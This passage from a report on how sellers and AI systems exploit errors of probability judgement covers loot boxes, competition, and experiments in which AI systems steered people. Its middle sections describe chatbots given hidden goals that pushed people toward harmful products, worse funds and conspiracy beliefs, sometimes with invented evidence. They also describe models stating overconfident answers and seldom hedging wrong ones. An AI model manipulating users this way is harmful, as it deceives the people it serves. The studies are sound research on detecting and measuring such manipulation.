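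Gan (2022), in *Gacha Game*, worked out the most profitable way to sell an item to someone who weights probabilities. The best method depends on whether the buyer can predict their own behaviour. A naive buyer knows the odds that a box contains the item but misjudges the chance that she will stop buying. She always thinks that the next box will be her last, so the seller does best by offering the same box forever. Suppose that the item is worth $100 to her and each box has a 1% chance of containing it. If she treats that 1% as 5.5%, a box feels worth $5.50. She will need 100 boxes on average, so she will spend about $550. Even if losing money hurts her 2.25 times as much as gaining the same amount pleases her, she will still spend about $245.

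A sophisticated buyer realises that she would keep buying. She also gives too much weight to the small chance of a very long and expensive run of failures, which puts her off. Gan shows that the seller should reassure her by letting her buy the item at its full value after a certain number of failures. The guarantee in *Genshin Impact* works similarly.

Liu and colleagues looked for selling rules under which probability weighting brings the seller no extra revenue. One such rule has the seller charge a fixed price for a random selection of items, with some restrictions on how the seller combines them. Under this rule, a 1% chance of a $100 item would sell for $5.50, but the seller could get $100 by selling the item outright. The rule protects buyers of digital goods, which cost almost nothing to copy, better than it protects buyers of raffle tickets for cash. Loot boxes avoid the rule because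 the player buys repeatedly, which makes the total cost of the item random even though each box has a fixed price.

Gan also distinguishes loot boxes from casinos. In the model, profit has no upper limit if the seller can pay out money as well as collect it, as a casino does. With loot boxes, money flows only from buyer to seller, and a sophisticated buyer will spend only a limited amount. The distinction disappears if players can sell their prizes for cash. In 2018, the Dutch gambling regulator studied ten games and found that four broke gambling law because players could trade the prizes outside the game.

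### When competition protects the buyer

In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them almost nothing, because competing shops sell apples to everyone at the ordinary price. But if they believe only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the farmer may charge them a fortune.

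Competition can also limit the profit from wrong probabilities. The organiser might be willing to pay £120 for rain cover that is worth £50 on average, but rival insurers would undercut one another until the price was close to £50 plus their costs. If several bettors knew that the chance of rain was 70%, they would bid up the price of her 50p tickets towards 70p. At 70p she would lose nothing on average, even though she would still be wrong about the chance of rain.

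Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that competition prevents Dutch books against people whose plans change over time. In Laibson's example, a person has 3, 2 and 1 units of goods to consume on three successive days. The person is impatient but wrongly expects to be more patient tomorrow. A trader with no rivals can offer one exchange today and another tomorrow. Each looks acceptable at the time, but together they leave the person with less on every day (about 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units). When traders compete, the person gets better terms and ends up with 3, 2 and 1 units. The theorem covers wrong beliefs about one's own future behaviour but not wrong beliefs about outside events such as rain, so it supports the insurance example only by analogy.

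Even under perfect competition, people can buy things that are bad for them. Heidhues and Kőszegi's review, *Behavioral Industrial Organization* (2018), describes a model of quack medicine in which a customer sees one patient recover by chance and concludes that the treatment always works. A lower price would save the customer money, but the treatment would still be worthless. Trading costs also weaken the protection that competition offers. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that Dutch books become plausible when trading is costly and people are wrong about their own future behaviour.

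Competition also works badly when the mistake concerns a fee that customers don't expect to pay. Suppose a bank account costs £50 a year to run. Half the customers underestimate their chance of going overdrawn and pay £40 in charges. The other half avoid the charges with an effort worth £10. Competing banks will then charge £30 for the account, because overdraft charges bring in an average of £20 more per customer. Careless customers pay £70, while careful ones pay £30 plus their effort. An honest bank that charges £50 with no extra fees can explain this to the careless customers, but they will then do better by staying with their current bank and avoiding the charges. Laibson calls this the curse of education, because teaching customers makes them less profitable without winning their business.

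Personalised private offers also weaken competition. The apple buyer is safe because the shop charges everyone the same price. Heidhues and Kőszegi discuss firms that use other information about customers to treat the naive ones differently. An insurer that knew how far the organiser overestimates small risks could quote her £115 and her neighbour £60. Rivals who can't see her quote don't know they could win her business with a lower one. She can regain some protection by asking other insurers for quotes, but only if she suspects she needs to.

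### Refusing to bet against someone who knows more

People can also protect themselves by asking why the other side wants the deal. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that if everyone reasons this way, and they have no other motive to trade, private information will not lead them to bet at all. Their example has two people who receive different evidence about the same event. Here it is as a bet about rain, with five possible weather patterns:

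| Pattern | Chance of this pattern and rain | Chance of this pattern and no rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ana can't distinguish pattern 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, with her instruments. Ben can't distinguish 2 from 3, or 4 from 5, with his. Today the pattern is 3, so rain and dry weather are equally likely. Ana knows only that the pattern is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of rain at two-thirds. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance of dry weather at two-thirds. If they consider nothing else, Ana will bet £1 on rain, Ben will bet £1 against it, and each will expect to profit.

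Now suppose each of them considers when the other would accept. In pattern 1, Ben would know that rain was likely and refuse. So if Ana sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the pattern must be 2, in which dry weather is more likely, and Ana should refuse. In pattern 5, Ana would know that dry weather was likely and refuse, so by the same reasoning Ben should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5". That leaves only pattern 3, in which the bet is no better than a coin toss, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn it down.

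This protection requires several steps of reasoning. Milgrom and Stokey show that one isn't enough. Ana might check that Ben would accept in both pattern 3 and pattern 4, conclude that she learns nothing from his acceptance, and bet. Heidhues and Kőszegi write that existing models of how firms exploit customers' mistakes assume that customers infer nothing from the offers they receive. They admit there is little direct evidence for this assumption, but find it plausible that someone who misunderstands a product will also fail to work out the seller's strategy.

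The theorem also assumes that nobody needs insurance. The organiser has a good reason to buy rain cover from an insurer who knows more about the weather than she does, since a washout could ruin her. If she refused every deal with a better-informed party, she would bear the whole risk herself. She therefore can't tell from the insurer's willingness to sell whether £120 is a reasonable price. She should be more wary of an offer made only to her than of one made to everybody, but a private quote may look the same as a standard one.

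### Learning from losses

Someone who keeps losing bets may eventually correct their probabilities, but this can be slow. Suppose that the organiser starts out considering a 70% chance of rain as plausible as a 50% chance. Each wet day multiplies the plausibility of 70% relative to 50% by 1.4, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.6. The Kelly bettor's money grows and shrinks by the same factors. By the time the evidence favours 70% by 19 to 1, which would make the organiser 95% sure, a Kelly bettor who has bet on each of those days has multiplied their money by 19. At the average rate, this takes about 36 bets, or 36 years if she bets on one concert a year.

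A Dutch book is much easier to learn from, because the victim loses whatever happens and can work this out from the prices alone. Loot box buyers could also learn from experience that they rarely stop when they plan to. But learning the odds doesn't help someone who already knows them and still gives small chances too much weight. Lessons may not carry over to new kinds of question either, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found when they trained people to be better calibrated. A seller who makes a different private offer each time can exploit this, because a customer who has learned to recognise overpriced rain cover may still overpay for a warranty.

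## Have AI systems been shown to exploit human errors of judgement?

A human seller has to guess which way customers err, but an AI system could learn this from records of people's choices, then test thousands of offers on a simulated customer before making one to a real customer. Experiments since 2020 have shown that AI systems can steer people towards worse choices and false beliefs. It is much less clear that the systems did so by exploiting errors about probability, because most of the experiments also exposed people to false claims, one-sided arguments or emotional pressure.

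### An opponent trained on people's choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan gave an early demonstration of AI exploiting weaknesses in human decisions. They used records of people playing a simple game to train a neural network to predict each player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. A second program then practised against this simulated player, because practising on real people would have taken far too long. It earned a point whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Once the program was good at steering the simulated player, the researchers tested it on new human players.

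In the first game, 157 people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and earned a cent for each smiley face. The program had to put exactly 25 rewards behind each square, but it could choose in which rounds to place them. People picked the square it was steering them towards 70% of the time, although equal rewards might suggest 50%.

The program mostly placed the unfavoured square's rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it. Suppose a player picks left on 70 rounds out of 100 and finds 23 of the 25 rewards there. If 22 of the 25 rewards on the right fall on those same 70 rounds, the player finds only three in 30 tries. Left seems to give a reward 33% of the time and right 10%, although both give one 25% of the time. The program also used the tendency of some players to switch back after trying the unfavoured square and getting nothing, which made it safe to put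 a reward behind that square on the next round.

These tactics depended on the particular way people make choices. When Dezfouli and colleagues instead trained the program against a standard learning algorithm, it could push the simulated human only to 58%.

The second game tested self-control. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common ones but not for the rare ones, which made up 10%. The program chose when the rare shapes appeared, without information about how the individual was playing. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The program put more of the rare shapes late in the game, when players were more likely to make mistakes.

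In the third game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program decided how much to pay back. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random. Another version, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them, so the method can also benefit the person it steers.

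CSIRO, the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, described the research as theoretical but its implications as "potentially quite staggering" (CSIRO, 2021). The games were far simpler than most real decisions, and the training needed data from hundreds of earlier players.

### Other research on reward games

Dezfouli and colleagues took the first game from earlier research on "choice engineering", which uses mathematical models to shape people's choices. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Yonatan Loewenstein, Ohad Dan and Ori Plonsky describe an academic competition based on the same kind of game, in which teams used either mathematical models or psychological principles to design reward schedules that would bias people's choices. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, a model of choice called CATIE beat both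 the psychological strategies and models based on a standard learning algorithm.

The competition tested its entries on 3,521 people, again with 25 rewards on each side. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes an entry that rewarded the favoured side in a regular sequence, with slowly lengthening gaps. If a player tried the other side, they got nothing at first and the regular sequence stopped. People may therefore prefer a side because they like its pattern, even if they don't think it gives rewards more often.

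In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted small neural networks to people's choices to study who is vulnerable to manipulation. The model of a person's ordinary behaviour predicted how far a manipulative schedule would move them (an absolute correlation of 0.60). About 36% of people resisted, and they had shown almost no preference between the options beforehand. George and colleagues propose using the same models to audit companies' reward systems, by checking whether users' behaviour has drifted outside its normal range.

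*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) extends the approach to language models, using versions of the choice and trust games to look for similar weaknesses. Musaffar (2026), in *Learning to Lie*, extends it to attacks on small teams of people and AI systems, using models of how people decide which teammate to listen to.

### Chatbots with hidden objectives

A chatbot can influence people without controlling their rewards. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first was meant to help the user. The second was secretly meant to promote a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics. All three were given the participant's personality traits.

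Participants faced either financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that didn't exist and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. People rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The main outcome was how often they switched to a harmful option:

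| Chatbot | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Secret goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Secret goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the helpful chatbot and 62.3% for the chatbot with a secret goal, but the difference is large either way. The list of tactics didn't increase harmful switches. Most people found even the manipulative chatbots helpful, although 29% of those who discussed purchases with the tactic-using version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The decisions were hypothetical.

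It can be hard to say whether a choice is a mistake, since people want different things. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had a significantly smaller effect.

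### Belief in conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rate how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100, and discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. (Thomas Costello is not the Costello who co-authored the noise model.)

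The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Average belief in the theory started at 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. However, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

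Later experiments tested whether safeguards helped:

| Chatbot | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
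| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o's standard safeguards made little difference, but an instruction to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against them instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when it was allowed to invent evidence, and belief in them fell by 14 points. All these models have since had successors, so the results show what such chatbots can do rather than how the models of late 2026 behave.

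False beliefs were also easy to correct, at least immediately. When a second chatbot conversation rebutted the false claims from the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

These ratings can be treated as probabilities. If the theory is false, raising someone's belief from 55% to 69% worsens their Brier score on that question from 0.30 to 0.48, while lowering their belief to 43% improves the score to 0.18. The chatbots could therefore make people's probability judgements much worse or much better.

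### Larger tests of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave their views on public policy, divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. Some then read one-sided information cards, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal. In one version, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear.

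The chatbot usually changed more minds than the cards on public policy and finance. The results on health were weaker. The version with instructions to manipulate made people more likely to change sides, but the version without them was less effective than the cards at strengthening views people already held. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the chatbot's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the secret goal. But using these tactics more often didn't consistently make it more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because ordinary arguments may have caused some of the change.

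Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tried to predict how far individuals' beliefs would shift. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial to the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. A harmful incentive doubled the odds of a shift towards the harmful belief.

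Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of manipulation, because it counts movement in either direction and includes conversations with no hidden incentive. The typical person hardly changed their rating.

Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the conversations and the initial ratings, and asked them to predict the final ones. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the size of the models' errors was close to that of a forecast that nobody would change their mind. That forecast would have been wrong by 15.7 points on average, compared with 14.3 for GPT-4o, the best of the four, and 16.6 for Llama 3.1. Personal details about the participants made little difference. Existing tools for detecting manipulative language did even worse, with eight of nine scores showing almost no relation to how much people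 changed their ratings.

### When the same methods improve judgement

The conspiracy experiments show that a chatbot can make people's beliefs more accurate, and it may also affect what they tell others. In the last of those experiments, people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share who said they would probably post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When it had instructions to argue for the theory, the share rose by less than 9 points with three of the models and fell by 21 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory anyway.

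*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in groups. Around the 2024 US election, 1,265 people rated political statements on a five-point scale, read other people's views and could then revise their ratings. Some also read a message from a chatbot, which drew on news articles and matched its style to the reader. Their ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for people who saw only human responses. The people who read the chatbot's messages also chose to follow people with more accurate views. The researchers had told the chatbot which statements were true, so the experiment did not test whether it could work that out by itself.

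Personalised advice can also improve people's choices. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot increased correct choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund. In Sabour and colleagues' study, 32% of people making financial decisions switched to the best option after talking to the helpful chatbot, compared with about 5% after talking to the manipulative ones.

People's beliefs were more accurate after the chatbot argued against the conspiracy theories, but they were not calibrated. Average belief in the theories was still about 43%, although an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

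### Which experiments exploit an error about probability?

Many of these experiments meet this report's definition of manipulation, because the chatbot withheld its real goal and people would probably have objected to it. That doesn't mean it exploited a mistake about probability. Someone can reason well and still reach a false conclusion from false evidence. Suppose a person thinks a theory is 55% likely and then hears evidence that would be 1.8 times as likely if the theory were true. Bayes' rule gives

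(0.55 × 1.8) / (0.55 × 1.8 + 0.45) ≈ 0.69

This is about as large as the average rise in the first conspiracy experiment. If the chatbot invented the evidence, the person's only mistake was believing it.

Part of the explanation may be that people overestimated the chance that the chatbot's claims were true, which would itself be an error about probability. People who trusted AI more did change their minds more, but Costello and colleagues didn't ask people how likely the claims were to be true. Belief also rose by 10.7 points in the most accurate quarter of the first experiment's pro-conspiracy conversations, which suggests that selective use of true facts can persuade people too.

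The other chatbot studies provide even less evidence of probability errors. Akbulut and colleagues' policy questions have no correct answer, and the manipulative tactics they studied relied mainly on emotions and social pressure. Greubel and colleagues showed that a chatbot can cause a clear mistake, but people can choose the worse fund without misjudging any probability. Some of Sabour and colleagues' participants may have underestimated the chance that a suspiciously cheap product was a scam, but this is a guess because nobody asked them to estimate it.

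The game with two squares comes closest to showing an AI system exploiting human errors of judgement. The program knew when each square would pay, which the players didn't, and used this to give them a misleading sample. But it created a false impression rather than exploiting an error that people already made. A careful statistician who assumed that all the rounds were alike would also have concluded that the favoured square paid more often. The players never stated any probabilities, and they may not have lost money by preferring one square, since choosing either square every time would have earned them 25 cents.

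### An experiment that would isolate the error

A better test would first measure people's errors, then have an AI system trade with them without being able to argue or lie. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of paying $1. Carla thinks the chance is 20% and Dev thinks it is 5%. A system that has learned their estimates sells Carla a ticket for 18 cents and buys one from Dev for 6 cents, making an average of 8 cents from Carla and 4 cents from Dev.

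The control group would face the same system with the customers' profiles swapped. The system would offer Carla 6 cents for a ticket she thinks is worth 20, and try to sell Dev a ticket for 18 cents when he thinks it is worth 5. Both would refuse, and the system would make nothing. Since the system has the true odds in both conditions, the difference in profit must come from its information about each person's error. The researchers could then tell everyone the true odds. If Carla still overpaid, the cause would be probability weighting rather than a false belief.

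No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison, though several include parts of it. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), people guessed the colours of cards from piles with known proportions of red and black. The researchers deliberately showed some players too many red or black cards, which is one way to create an error of known size. They were studying how people use an AI system's advice, not whether the system could exploit them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also examines reliance on AI, together with people's neglect of base rates.

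Theoretical work is further ahead than demonstrations. *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (2019) considers how a defender could mislead an attacker who weights probabilities as prospect theory predicts. In its example, one action is worth 2.5 on average and another 2.3, but the attacker perceives them as worth 1.86 and 2.07, and so picks the worse one.

An AI system would still have to discover each customer's errors. Khaw and colleagues could measure each person's biases precisely, because each person had watched 10,000 rings come out of a box. A chatbot may have only a short conversation to learn from, and the models that Shen and colleagues tested could barely predict how such a conversation would change someone's mind.

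## How do people respond to the confidence an AI system states?

An AI system can change people's minds without information about their individual errors, because people often have little to judge its answers by except how confident it sounds. People tend to trust a model's usual explanations too much, and they interpret words such as "likely" as different probabilities from those the model uses them to express. They can learn to correct for an overconfident system if they quickly find out when it was wrong. Some researchers have also deliberately distorted the confidence an AI system states to help people make better use of its advice.

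### The calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between how confident people are in an AI model's answer and the probability the model assigns to that answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured it in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using experiments with 301 people. They collected multiple-choice exam answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia answers from GPT-4o mini, and recorded the internal probability each model gave its answer. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

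| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | The model's own | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| | People's, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Resolution (0.5 is chance) | The model's own | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| | People's, usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| | People's, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

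On the exam questions, people's estimates were off by 26 to 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. On the trivia, people were only slightly worse calibrated than the model. But in all three cases, the model's internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's estimates did. Steyvers and colleagues measured resolution the same way Cash and colleagues did.

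The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues chose to include many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large trivia sample right, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone who roughly knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy here. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the whole exam (51%).

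Longer explanations also made people more confident. In a second set of experiments, the models gave long explanations, short ones, or just the answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones (resolution of 0.54, against 0.57 with no explanation).

The same experiments varied how sure the model sounded. People trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "I am sure" only when the internal probability was above 75%. People's calibration and resolution were both better in these judgements, which are shown in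 the table's rows for matched wording.

Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because nobody in the experiment used a system that hedged reliably and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Still, for GPT-3.5, the average result over all the cut-offs they tried was better than with the usual explanations (an ECE of 0.203 and resolution of 0.65).

Matched wording didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert.

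### How often models warn their users

Models seldom give such warnings unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged only 25% of their wrong answers. They hedged 11% of their right answers, and the difference was too small to be much use. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones, and the wording had a resolution of 0.56. When questions left out essential information, such as which person they were about, the models stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information in only 6% of their attempts to answer.

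Hedging may also depend on the user's tone. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If so, people may get less information about risk when they need it most.

Good hedges can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read a worker's replies to instructions about placing puzzle pieces and rated how likely it was that the worker had chosen the right piece. With generic replies, they rated right and wrong choices the same. With hedged replies, they rated right choices 28 points higher than wrong ones, about the same difference as when they could see the puzzle board. A "self-hedged" version sounded just as unsure but produced a difference of only 9 points, so a system needs to hedge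 more on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### What "likely" means

People can misunderstand even a model that hedges at the right moments if they and the model attach different probabilities to the same words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models gave for 11 expressions with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people, though people disagree widely about that word.

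The differences for "likely" and "unlikely" were smaller. People's average numbers for the two words add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models' numbers were on average about 5 points higher per word. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some expressions but not others. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), about Kejriwal's research, reports a larger gap for "likely", which models use to mean 80% and people take to mean 65%.

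These misunderstandings make an event seem less probable than the model estimated. Suppose a medical chatbot estimates a 20% chance of a side effect and calls it "unlikely", which the patient takes to mean 15%. The patient is falsely reassured, even though the estimate was correct. If the chatbot says that recovery is "likely", the same mismatch makes the patient too pessimistic. The calibration gap, by contrast, concerns how much people trust an answer, and they usually trust it too much.

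Some models don't use these words consistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four models, all small, did worse than the 25-point average error they would have had by answering 50% every time. Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models gave the same word a higher number when it was attached to a statement they already treated as true. People do this too, but much less.

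One remedy is to interpret an expression of confidence by how often the answers it accompanies have been correct, rather than by its usual meaning. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* describes an algorithm called VOCAL that does this by finding the probability for each expression that best fits a model's past answers. The concert organiser did much the same when she used her log to read the AI system's 90% as 60%. The simplest remedy is to ask for a number, although the number may also be overconfident.

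### Learning to correct an overconfident system

People can learn to make such corrections without a log. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI system's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgement. Participants had to say whether the AI was right, and immediately found out whether they were correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. It was right half the time in all four versions of the task, and each person saw only one version:

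| The AI's stated confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

In the overconfident version, the AI typically stated around 90% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. People had to learn that a stated confidence of 60% was a sign of a wrong answer, and most did. The reversed version was much harder. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who saw it were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions.

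Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence c into v, the chance that the person thinks it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Khaw and colleagues used the same kind of formula, where b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how much attention they pay to its stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes that confidence at face value. People started with an average b of 0.60, so they thought the AI was about 65% likely to be right when its stated confidence was 50%.

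After each round, the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

new b = b + α · (g − v)

new w = w + α′ · (g − v) · log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and α′ vary by person and by whether the AI was right. Suppose someone in the overconfident group starts with b = 0.62 and w = 0.55. When the AI states 90%, they think it is 86% likely to be right. If the AI is wrong, updating at the group's average learning rates (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w) reduces b to 0.22 and w to 0.46. The next time the AI states 90%, they will think it is 77% likely to be right.

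By the end, this group's average b had fallen to −1.9 and its average w had risen to about 2.8. People with those values would think the AI was about 32% likely to be right when it stated 60%, down from about 70% at the start. They would still have overestimated the AI when it stated 70%, thinking it was right about 60% of the time when it was right only about a quarter of the time. In the reversed version, people who learned the pattern ended with a w of about −2, so they trusted the AI less when it was more confident. Among those who didn't learn it, w ended near zero, which means they had stopped paying attention to the AI's confidence.

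The experiment made learning unusually easy. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the AI's confidence was higher for the right answer in more than 99% of possible pairs, while the figure for the hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* was 56%. The AI was also wrong half the time, so people saw plenty of mistakes. Its bias never changed, whereas a chatbot's bias may change when its developer replaces the model, which may happen every few months.

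People rarely get immediate feedback on an AI system's answers outside the laboratory. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract may not find out whether the answer was right until there is a dispute, if ever. A bank that follows an AI system's advice to refuse a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. People also tend to ask about things they can't check for themselves, so a confident mistake may look just like a correct answer.

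### Advice that makes people overconfident

When people get no feedback, advice from a model can make them both more accurate and more overconfident. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people yes/no questions that required some reasoning. Without help, people got 66% right with an average confidence of 70%. Some then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 and could revise their own answer and confidence. All three models were much more overconfident than people on these questions.

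Seeing a model's answer raised accuracy by about 6 or 7 points, but it raised confidence more, so overconfidence grew by 4.2 points. When people also saw the model's stated confidence, overconfidence grew by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy. Almost all of these effects came from people who were initially less sure of their answers.

For most purposes, the gain in accuracy probably outweighs the extra overconfidence. If everyone had the same confidence in every answer, going from 66% accuracy at 70% confidence to 72% accuracy at 80% confidence would improve the Brier score from 0.226 to 0.208. But someone who should act only if they are at least 75% likely to be right would now act, even though they would be right only 72% of the time. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that if people invest more when they feel surer of success, overconfidence can cost them more than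 they gain from better answers.

The harm from advice was clearer when the models were less sure. Answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90% did not make people more accurate, but still made them more overconfident. The people in this study apparently didn't realise that 80% was low for these models. Some newer models state their confidence more accurately, so showing it might do less harm today.

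### Who gains most from AI help

People need to judge their own knowledge as well as the AI system's. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person in each photograph was over 21. For half the photographs, some participants also saw a calibrated AI estimate. They knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

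The AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. People who were worse at the task without help gained more. Among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability more accurately also gained more. A one standard deviation improvement in this self-knowledge added about 1.4 points to the gain. From these results, Caplin and colleagues estimated that people with low ability who knew it would gain nearly 10 points, while people with high ability who misjudged it would gain under 3.

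People can be overconfident or underconfident in their own judgement. Overconfident participants lost more when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, and less confident ones lost more when it was wrong. Overconfidence was more common, affecting about 80% of people working alone. Of those with AI help, 68% would have done better by copying the AI.

Caplin and colleagues also estimated that AI help reduced the gap between strong and weak performers (at the 75th and 25th percentiles) from 5.8 points to 3.9. They projected that the gap would have fallen to 2.3 if everyone had known their own ability exactly, but they only measured people's self-knowledge and did not change it. People who know their own ability may differ in other ways that help them use AI, although accounting for scores on a reasoning test made little difference.

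### Distorting the number to help people

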